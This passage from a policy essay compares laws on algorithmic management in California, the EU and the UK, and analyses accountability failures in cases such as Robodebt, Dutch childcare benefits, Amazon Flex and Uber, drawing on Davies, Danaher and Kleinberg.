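The word "primarily" matters a great deal because few employers leave these decisions entirely to software. A study for the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that most algorithmic management in Europe assists managers rather than fully automating their decisions. If the same is true in California, the ban on relying "solely" on a system will affect few dismissals.

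### The version Newsom vetoed

State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, had tried a year earlier with SB 7. That bill would have required employers to tell workers in advance about any system used for decisions about them if it would foreseeably affect them, and to keep an updated list of all such systems, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). It would also have barred employers from relying "primarily" on a system without human oversight (McNerney's office, *CA Legislature OK’s McNerney’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’ to Ensure Human Oversight*).

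Newsom vetoed it, objecting to its "unfocused notification" requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He had a point, since workers who receive notices about every scheduling tool may stop reading them. But a notice limited to software that can lead to discipline would have met much of this objection and told Teresa about the score while she could still do something about it. SB 947 requires a notice only after the decision.

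The legislature also weakened the new bill before passing it. One version, described in another analysis for the California Legislature, would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the only or main data for decisions about workers. It would also have given workers a copy of their own data from the previous 12 months, whereas the final act entitles them only to a description. Legislators also deleted workers' right to sue for damages, according to CalMatters. The Assembly passed the bill by 53 votes to 14 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 28 to 10.

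The California Legislature (2026) lists the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's official source. McNerney argued that employers were using AI to raise productivity and save money with "no safeguards in place to prevent harm to workers" (MLex, *Calif. legislature approves No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026). He overlooked the privacy regulations and ordinary employment law, though neither guarantees that a human has reviewed a dismissed employee's case.

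Employers opposed the bill, including hospitals, which did so through a coalition, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026). CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's note for employers, warned of significant new obligations that overlap with existing regulations. The act removes some of this overlap by excusing employers who give its notice from most similar notices under state law. Employers could also argue that a supervisor's judgment isn't always fairer than a score, and Green's evidence about American judges supports this. But the act still lets firms use scores, provided somebody checks them before an employee loses her job.

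The act also does not apply if a collective agreement waives it in clear terms, sets pay and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". A strong union could use this exemption to replace a manager's quick check with a hearing that its own representative attends. The act does not specify how much protection an agreement must provide, so a weak union might accept much less.

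### Five hundred dollars per violation

Under California's SB 947, the Labor Commissioner may investigate violations, order temporary relief and issue citations, and public prosecutors may sue. An employee can use the state's Private Attorneys General Act to sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, but she cannot sue for her own losses. National Law Review points out that she cannot recover lost wages or compensation for distress under SB 947.

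The penalty is US$500 per violation. If a proper review costs the company US$100, skipping it saves money unless the company has at least a one-in-five chance of being caught. If the company also omits the notice and the authorities treat this as a second violation, the threshold falls to one in ten. Punitive damages and the other side's legal fees could cost far more than the penalty, so a cautious company might comply anyway. But these amounts do not depend on what the dismissal cost the worker. The penalty is US$500 whether the worker loses US$20,000 in wages or finds a new job the next day.

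A proposed federal law, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let workers sue for their actual losses or for up to US$20,000 per violation, and twice that if the violation was wilful or repeated. According to National Law Review, the bill is unlikely to advance. New York and New Jersey are considering bills similar to California's.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers the kind of worker California left out. Its rules on algorithmic management apply to people who find work through a digital platform, such as drivers and couriers, including those who are genuinely self-employed. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

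The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it makes no exception for consent or contracts. The platform must give written reasons for the decision. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate the worker.

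The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, and to ensure that those people have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this job. If STAT's account is right, a similar rule would have helped naviHealth's case managers, who risked their jobs if they departed too far from the prediction. California's act protects any employee who helps to enforce it, which might cover a manager who refuses to corroborate a score, but it does not mention reviewers.

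A reviewer who is protected from dismissal may still be careless, and the protection does little to help one whose employer gives her 200 cases a day. A platform could also comply with the ban on penalties and still reward reviewers for speed. The phrase "taken by a human" leaves room for the same dispute as in Amsterdam.

The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that these facts include the platform's use of automated monitoring and decisions. A company that manages people closely through an app may therefore be providing evidence that it employs them. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

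At least one country, Greece, was still working on its law in the final week before the deadline. A parliamentary committee began to discuss the bill on 25 November, according to Flash.gr's *Εργασιακό νομοσχέδιο*. The bill would bar software from shutting a courier out of an app because of a low rating alone. The platform would also have to assess whether its system endangered couriers, for example by pressing them to finish deliveries in extreme weather. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to incorporate the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. Until a country does so, a courier there may struggle to enforce these rights against a private platform, because EU directives generally bind companies only through national law.

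### The AI Act's postponed duties

For workers outside the platforms, the EU's main new law is the AI Act. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit people, evaluate their performance, allocate tasks based on their behaviour or decide on promotion and dismissal. Most duties fall on the companies that develop these systems. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape (2026) explains that an employer who uses such a system mainly has to inform workers beforehand and ensure human oversight. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

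The act requires developers to design such systems so that the overseer can understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias. This is stricter than California's requirement of human corroboration, but the experiments suggest that awareness of this bias alone is a weak safeguard.

The AI Act also does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The program that dismissed Ines, with its fixed threshold of 70, would probably fall outside it, as would a formula like Robodebt's averaging if a European employer used one. A firm can therefore harm people with simple software without having to follow the act, even though a fixed rule would be easier to explain than a learned model.

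### The British approach

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, inherited from EU law, with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. A company may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, although stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. The company must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

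Requiring human review only when someone objects has some advantages over requiring a human to approve every decision. Suppose a firm has about 83 hours of reviewing time for 1,000 automated decisions. If it must review all of them, each gets five minutes. If it reviews only the 100 that people object to, each gets 50 minutes, and the reviewer can hear the worker's side. The firm also has less reason to pretend that a human made the original decision.

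The British approach gives no review to people who do not object. Few people objected after the Dutch benefits model had selected them, and in 2026 many Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. The British approach may work well for a refused holiday request, but a dismissal can do serious harm because the worker may lose her income before anyone reads her objection.

The British government has asked for views on workplace monitoring technology and on three broad options for intervention, according to the law firm Littler. Its proposed principles include human oversight and accountability, and it thinks employers do not consistently understand or apply the existing protections.

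### What each law gives a worker

| | Human reviewer | Reasons | Who answers, and how | Workers' say before adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947 | Required if the employer relies primarily on the system | Notice afterwards, and a description of the employee's own data on request | Employer, mostly through state enforcement, at US$500 per violation | None required |
| Platform Work Directive | A human must decide on suspension or dismissal, with protection for overriding the system | Written reasons | Platform, which must correct the decision or compensate the worker | Information and consultation |
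| AI Act (from December 2027) | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Notice before use, and an explanation of some decisions | Developer and employer, mainly through regulators | Information, but no right to negotiate |
| UK law (since February 2026) | On request, after the decision | Information about the decision | Company, under data protection law | None required |

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to creating an accountable decision-maker. It requires a human reviewer with authority and training, protects reviewers who disagree with the software, and gives workers reasons they can dispute. But it does not guarantee reviewers enough time for each case, and it makes the platform, rather than the reviewer, answer for the result. A reviewer who knows nothing beyond the software's own data could satisfy California's act.

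None of these laws requires the employer to tell a worker who chose the threshold or the target. In Teresa's case, the manager might have to explain why he confirmed her score, but she would still not know who decided to count every pause as idle time. A human reviewer does little about a bad rule if his job is to check whether the software applied it correctly.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission plans to extend some of these protections to ordinary employees through a Quality Jobs Act. In early December 2026 it was still preparing to present the proposal, according to Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità*. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* noted that in August the Commission had not yet confirmed whether it would propose a single directive or several laws.

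The European Commission has so far described its aims for algorithmic management only in general terms. The topic is one of five on which it consulted unions and employers until 28 September. Its announcement, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), says that action in this area would make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protect employees from excessive monitoring. These aims could lead to anything from a guidance document to a ban on dismissal by software.

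The European Trade Union Confederation demanded binding legislation in July, complaining that the Commission's options often included measures without legal force, according to industriAll Europe. The European Parliament had called for a directive on algorithmic management in December 2025. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and says that job quality in Europe is generally good. S&D Group's *S&D Conference on Quality Jobs* quotes Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, as saying that guidance can be useful but that "rules are how we make sure that these rights remain a reality".

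*Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy blueprint from a research project at Oxford, sets out eight options, including a ban on automated termination and a right to accurate employment decisions. Under California's act, the company can defend Teresa's dismissal by proving that it followed the required steps. A right to an accurate decision would let her argue that the score was wrong because the lift had been broken, even if the manager had followed the procedure carefully. The right would work better for recorded facts than for opinions, since employers might reply that many judgments about staff, such as whether someone shows initiative, have no accurate answer.

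Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) argues for involving workers earlier, through collective bargaining over whether and how firms introduce automated management systems, and over later changes to them. Pay, working time, performance targets and disciplinary rules are normally subjects for negotiation. If an employer buys software with these choices built in, a target that a union would once have bargained over may look like a technical necessity. The article calls consultation too weak, because an employer can invite comments shortly before installation and then ignore them. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, also argues for bargaining over algorithmic control in the United States.

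Social Europe also argues that employers should remain responsible for software they buy, and that suppliers should answer for its flaws. This would have prevented the cleaning company and its supplier from referring Ines to each other. In a survey it cites, 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger EU firms already used AI or algorithmic management. Yet 49 per cent of the employers surveyed did not trust such systems with decisions about their workforce, so employers may have their own reasons to want better safeguards.

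### Consultation in three German firms

The OECD ran an experiment at three German manufacturing firms to test whether involving workers leads to better systems. Workers, managers and works councils (bodies elected by a firm's employees) discussed the design of such technology together. According to Social Europe, the consultations could produce designs that were "judged to preserve productivity gains while improving job quality".

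This evidence is weaker than it may sound. A judgment about a design doesn't show what happens after a firm has used it for a year, and three firms are too few to show how often consultation succeeds. German firms are also used to consultation. A works council there generally has to agree before an employer introduces technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, so managers have a strong reason to take its objections seriously. The same meeting might achieve little in a Californian warehouse without a union, where the manager could install the original design despite any objections.

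Still, the result is plausible, because workers know things about their jobs that designers don't. Teresa's colleagues could have told the company about the lift, and the cleaners could have told theirs about the basements. A designer who learns this beforehand can prevent the mistaken scores, whereas a reviewer who learns it later can save only one person's job. But consultation cannot anticipate every fault, and somebody will still need to notice if a lift breaks down after the system is installed.

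## What the cases share and where they differ

In all the scandals, company cases and agent experiments, somebody chose the rule, the model or at least the goal. The cases differ in who could see the reasons for a decision, who could stop it and who answered for it.

| Case | Who chose the rule or model? | Who could see the reasons in a single case? | Who could stop or reverse the decision? | Who answered afterwards? |
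|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Human Services officials devised it, and a Cabinet committee approved it | Officials who knew the formula, but not recipients | Ministers and department heads for the scheme, a tribunal for single debts | The government, with refunds and compensation; two officials, for misleading others |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament passed the benefits law, and the benefits service built the model | Staff who trained the model, but not reviewers or parents | A reviewer for one application, managers for the model | The cabinet, by resigning; the finance ministry, by paying fines |
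| Amazon's warehouses | Unnamed people at Amazon | Supervisors, who could look up scans | Supervisors, according to Amazon, though its own lawyer had said otherwise | Amazon, in France, for how it stored data |
| Amazon Flex | Amazon's managers and engineers | Nobody had all the facts | Appeals staff with little time | Nobody answered to the driver |
| Uber | Unnamed people at Uber | Uber's risk team, but not most of the drivers who sued | Either of two reviewers, on paper | Uber, in court and before a regulator |
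| UnitedHealth | naviHealth's developers and managers | Case managers and medical directors | Case managers by approving care, medical directors by not refusing it | Nobody yet; a lawsuit is pending |
| Cigna | Unnamed people at Cigna | A doctor, if she had time to open the file | The doctor who signed the batch | Nobody yet; a lawsuit is pending |
| Anthropic's office shop | Anthropic and Andon Labs set the goal, and the agent set prices | Staff who read the agent's messages | The same staff | Anthropic, in its published reports |
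| Andon Market's dismissal | Andon Labs set the goal, and its agent wrote the attendance policy | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, so far mainly to journalists |

Few names appear in the first column. The public learned who had devised Robodebt because two inquiries could compel people to testify, and no one had comparable powers to investigate Amazon's targets or Uber's fraud rules. The last column lists mostly organisations, and some of those listed answered for something other than the decision itself. Amazon was fined in France for keeping data too long, and the findings against the two Australian officials concern what they told other officials.

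Accountability was clearest in the two agent experiments, where the people who had set the goal could also read the messages and step in. But these were tiny businesses whose owners were watching for mistakes.

### Four ways to lose an owner

An organisation can remove the human check from a decision. Under Robodebt, staff no longer had to ask an employer for dates before raising a debt, and Uber's software blocked some drivers before anybody had read their files. An organisation can also keep the sign-off but leave no time for a check, as Cigna did if its doctors really had about a second for each claim.

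An organisation can keep the reviewer but withhold the reasons from her, as the Dutch benefits service did. It can also give her the reasons and penalise her for disagreeing. If STAT's reporting is right, naviHealth's case managers knew their patients well but risked their jobs by acting on what they knew, so more information would not have helped them much.

Finally, responsibility can be split between the designer, supplier and user of a system, as it was when the cleaning company and its software supplier referred Ines to each other. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish responsibility, which is the obligation to carry out a task, from accountability, which is liability for ensuring that somebody carries it out properly. A manager can delegate responsibility but usually can't delegate accountability, so a firm may pay a supplier to score its staff and still have to answer for the scores.

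A remedy for one of these faults can worsen another. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of wrongful dismissals, and the firm adds a second reviewer who must also agree to each dismissal. If both are equally careful and make their mistakes independently, together they catch 96 per cent. But if each relies on the other and catches only 40 per cent, together they catch 64 per cent, fewer than the first reviewer caught alone. The firm is also paying for a second reviewer, and each reviewer can now say that the other agreed.

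### Was the software too complex to understand?

In most of these cases, people could understand the software, so its opacity does not explain the loss of accountable decision-makers, although many people assume it does. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, Cigna compared pairs of codes, and Amazon's warehouse indicators used fixed thresholds. Even the Dutch model, which learned from data, produced scorecards that its developers could read.

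In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher blames secrecy and learned models that are hard to explain, as the sociologist Jenna Burrell does. He adds that programmers build new software on top of old, so a result may depend on many programs that no one person has studied together. Secrecy explains much more in these cases than learned models do. Parents could not dispute a risk score they did not know existed, however simple the score was.

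Welfare organisations had worked out Robodebt's error and described it to the minister by the end of 2016, yet the scheme continued for almost three years, so secrecy does not fully explain this case either. The critics understood the formula, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme had to give them a satisfactory answer. Stephen Normandin's appeal against his dismissal from Flex failed in much the same way.

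Complexity may still matter more than these cases suggest. Simple arithmetic was enough to show that averaging produced false debts. If a learned model had produced equally false debts for reasons nobody could explain, its victims might never have proved the debts false, and there might have been no scandal to study.

### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies attributes the problem to how organisations are structured. He describes "accountability sinks", systems that delegate decisions to a complex rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. According to a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a sink has to "break a link" so that feedback from the people affected cannot change how the system works. The same page gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to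 improve the accounts. When a guest later finds that her room isn't ready, she can complain only to a clerk, who can offer a voucher but cannot reach the executive.

An accountability sink can exist without software. In 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport without import papers. The Dutch agriculture department ordered their destruction, and KLM staff put them through an industrial shredder. The airline later called the order unethical but said its employees had acted "formally correctly". *Accountability sinks*, a 250bpm blog post, quotes Davies's comment that the only safeguard was a vague expectation that staff would disobey an order if its consequences were grotesque enough. Davies thinks it unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth. A reviewer who has confirmed 99 correct fraud flags is in much the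 same position when the next one is wrong.

Several of the cases closely fit the description. Robodebt's staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and the tribunal's rulings corrected individual debts without changing the formula. At Flex, what drivers told support staff often did not affect the drivers' ratings.

Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This explains why shouting at a hotel clerk is pointless. But the law is too simple for Cigna's doctors, who had the power to change a decision but hardly any time to do so. It could also reward managers for giving up their powers. If the cleaning company's operations director had removed the option to override the score, she could have said afterwards that she was unable to change it. The law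 works better if it also applies to her purchase of the program, when she could have insisted on an override.

### Intent, neglect or saving money

Davies begins with the hypothesis that organisations tend to restructure themselves to reduce personal responsibility for their actions until a crisis results. He quickly softens it, according to the New Statesman review *The end of accountability* (2024). In his view, the change can happen without anyone planning it. In an interview described in New Books Network's *The Unaccountability Machine*, he says that "the system is not conscious and so does not have incentives", although it responds to stimuli in consistent ways.

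The hypothesis is hard to test because any crisis confirms it, while an organisation without one may simply not have reached it yet. An organisation that kept its staff responsible without being forced to would count against a strong version of the hypothesis. The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County is a possible example, since staff could still depart from the program's score after the county introduced it.

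The evidence of intent is strongest for Robodebt, but even there it is limited. Investigators found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled other officials, but did not find that either of them wanted people to repay money they did not owe. Other faults look like neglect. Nobody had documented the early training of the Dutch model, and the designers of Flex had not expected drivers to accept jobs from so far away.

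Nearly all the cases involved saving money or time. The Australian government expected large savings, and the Dutch tax authority used a €3,000 threshold to process payment requests faster. Flex's managers reportedly decided that mistakes were cheaper than investigating them, a calculation that is worse than neglect. 250bpm describes an unnamed credit company whose cards had room for only 24 characters. When employees pointed out that some applicants had longer names, the business team decided to reject those applications because there were so few. A rejected applicant would not have learned the reason. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates how a deliberate decision can later look like a technical limit.

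Most of the evidence therefore suggests that people wanted to save money and tolerated errors they could foresee. The private cases are less certain than Robodebt because few investigators could make the companies' managers explain themselves, so any failure to find intent at Amazon or Cigna may only mean that nobody had the power to look for it.

### The case for software

Defenders of automated decisions can point out that human managers and officials are often opaque and biased too. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about hiring and similar choices. If a manager rejects a woman for a job and she sues, a court has to find out why he rejected her. He may lie, or he may not know, because people often make such choices automatically and invent their reasons afterwards. Nobody can rerun his decision with a male applicant who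 is otherwise identical.

An investigator can test how software makes decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs. The "trainer" learns from past data how to predict some outcome, such as sales, and produces a "screener" that scores each applicant. Reading the code may not reveal what the screener will do, but an investigator can run it, change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes. She can also examine how people chose the outcome to predict, the information to use and the examples to learn from. If a firm says it chose to predict punctuality because it values punctual staff, but it has promoted people for their sales for years, she can use its own records to contradict it. An outside expert can also train another model on the same data. If that model predicts much better, the firm may have tampered with its own.

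The scale of automated decisions can also help to expose bias. Adensamer and colleagues call the prejudice of individual officials "retail bias" and the bias of a system applied to everybody "wholesale bias". Wholesale bias harms more people, but it is easier to prove. If a caseworker handles 50 applicants from each of two groups and refuses six from one and five from the other, the refusal rates are 12 and 10 per cent, but the gap is one person and could easily be chance. If a program handles 20,000 from each group and refuses them at the same rates, the gap is 400 people, which chance would almost never produce.

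Kleinberg and colleagues also expect better decisions. Earlier research on New York courts suggested that an algorithm for choosing which defendants to hold before trial could, in principle, let the city jail 42 per cent fewer of them with no increase in crime. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2023) adds in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* that software used by public agencies cannot take bribes or pursue its own interests, and that its designers have to state its goal precisely. He compares it to a thermometer, because an inspector who fines a food company for warm storage has to show only that the thermometer measures accurately, not explain how it works.

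Both arguments defend automation only when it is done carefully. Coglianese describes systems that an agency has tested and audited. Testing Robodebt's averages against people's actual fortnightly earnings could not have validated them as a general method. Coglianese also fears that automated agencies will lack empathy, so people must still be able to speak to a human who acknowledges their situation. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that the benefits "do not happen automatically". Unless the law requires organisations to store the model and its training data and make both available for testing, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

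### Danaher's reply

Danaher accepts that software might decide better and more fairly than officials, but denies that this settles whether a government may rule by it. He calls such rule "algocracy", a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in and understand public decisions. He worries about legitimacy, which coercive public decisions need in order to have rightful authority over people.

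He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. A court shouldn't mistreat witnesses even if this makes its verdicts more accurate, and treating everybody respectfully doesn't make up for repeatedly reaching disastrous verdicts. He also thinks the people subject to a procedure must be able to understand it and take part. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

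Danaher's illustration comes from Amazon's warehouses, where software stores each item wherever there is shelf space, so a book may lie next to a kettle. The workers know that this saves space, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions could become just as hard for people to follow. It would not be enough for taxpayers to know that a program selects likely tax evaders for audits. They need not understand every detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses.

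Few people understand welfare law, but they can usually read it or ask a lawyer to, which is one reply to the objection that ordinary bureaucracy fails this test as well. *The Root of Algocratic Illegitimacy*, a paper on Danaher's argument, raises another difficulty by arguing that opacity makes rule illegitimate only through the rights and obligations that are violated as a result. On that view, the secrecy of the Dutch model was wrong because it left parents unable to contest how the authority had treated them.

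The scandals cannot settle this dispute, because their results were both bad and hard to understand. A better test would be a system that nearly always decides correctly but that nobody can understand. Danaher would still object to it. His argument is weaker against Kleinberg and colleagues on whether a court can prove discrimination. Both arguments may be right, because an expert could audit a model thoroughly while the people affected by its decisions understand nothing about it.

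### What the records achieved

The Dutch case best supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument. The data protection regulator could read from the scorecards how much nationality counted, which nobody could have done with a prejudiced caseworker. But staff had already removed the indicator by the time the records proved the discrimination, and the records did not cover the model's first years.

In the other cases, the most useful records showed what people had done. Drafts and letters showed how Robodebt's legal warning had disappeared, while the formula showed only that the debts were wrong. The courts in the UnitedHealth and Uber cases asked for evidence of how staff had worked. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a properly regulated system would record each time a human overrode it. That record could have largely settled the dispute over Amazon's supervisors.

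Keeping records also has drawbacks, as Amazon's French fine shows. A law that requires firms to keep evidence for auditors must also limit who else may use that evidence, or the law will increase surveillance of the workers it is meant to protect.

Documents may also fail to show what a person knew. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate Robodebt, it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. It later did investigate, drawing on the Royal Commission's evidence, further documents and more than 40 witnesses, according to its *Monthly update March 2026* (2026). Withnell's admissions were crucial, but prosecutors cannot use them against him.

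Some industries deliberately make a similar trade. 250bpm recounts a 1991 collision at Los Angeles airport that killed 35 people. The controller who had cleared a jet to land on an occupied runway told her supervisor what she thought had happened and later testified at a public hearing. Nobody punished her, and investigators could examine the conditions in the control tower. She was still accountable in the sense that she had to explain herself. But a mistake made under pressure is different from hiding legal advice, and people who suffered under Robodebt may reasonably want more than an explanation. One of them called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

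### Agencies and firms

A welfare recipient cannot take her claim to a competing government, so she depends on courts, inquiries and elections. In Australia, a court case ended averaging, and a newly elected government set up the Royal Commission. By June 2024, the public service commissioner had also found that four serving and three former officials had breached their duties, according to The Canberra Times. Their agency heads could fine, reprimand or demote those still serving.

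These institutions were slow and not always open. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the anti-corruption commission for hearing 39 witnesses in private, including four employees of the accounting firm PwC. The commission wanted to avoid prejudicing any later trial, but the article counters that New South Wales has convicted public figures after they testified at its own commission's public hearings.

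A worker or customer can leave a firm, at least in theory, and has a contract that a court may enforce. Leaving puts pressure on a firm only if the people who leave are expensive to replace, and Flex's managers reportedly counted on a steady supply of new drivers. Leaving also doesn't reveal why the software made a mistake. Contracts can help, as UnitedHealth's patients hope, but the firm usually writes them. Firms can also claim trade secrecy, as Uber did, whereas Australia's Royal Commission could demand the government's documents.

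The contrast is smaller than it looks, because most information about the firms came from public institutions or journalists. A private employer that no regulator or reporter examines may never have to explain itself.

The penalties also fall on different people. The Dutch finance ministry paid its fines with public money, whereas Uber's owners will bear the cost if its fine survives the appeal. A firm therefore has a stronger financial reason than a ministry to avoid another fine. Losing office or reputation probably matters more to a minister.

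### The systems nobody investigates

A firm can observe how well people perform only if it hires them, so a model trained on its staff has no direct evidence about the applicants the firm rejected. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Research on automated decisions has a similar gap, because journalists, courts and parliaments investigate systems that have gone wrong and seldom study one that has paid the right benefits for ten years.

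This makes it risky to infer causes from scandals. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 automated systems, 50 of which do serious harm. Investigators examine ten of the harmful ones and find that in eight of them staff could not see the reasons for a decision. If the same is true of 760 of the 950 harmless systems, the share is 80 per cent in both groups, and the finding does not explain why some systems do harm. The Dutch benefits service's study was useful because it included a comparison group.

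Two sources might supply the missing comparison. Coglianese says that Estonia saves an estimated 2 per cent of its national income each year by automating public services, and that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model to predict suicide risk because it does better than experienced psychiatrists. These are an advocate's examples, and neither savings nor accurate predictions show that anybody answers for the mistakes. The OECD's survey of managers covers ordinary firms as well as notorious ones, but it did not count wrong decisions.

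A system that seems free of problems may have victims who have not been heard. A researcher looking for successful systems in mid-2017 who relied on the Ombudsman's report could have included Robodebt.
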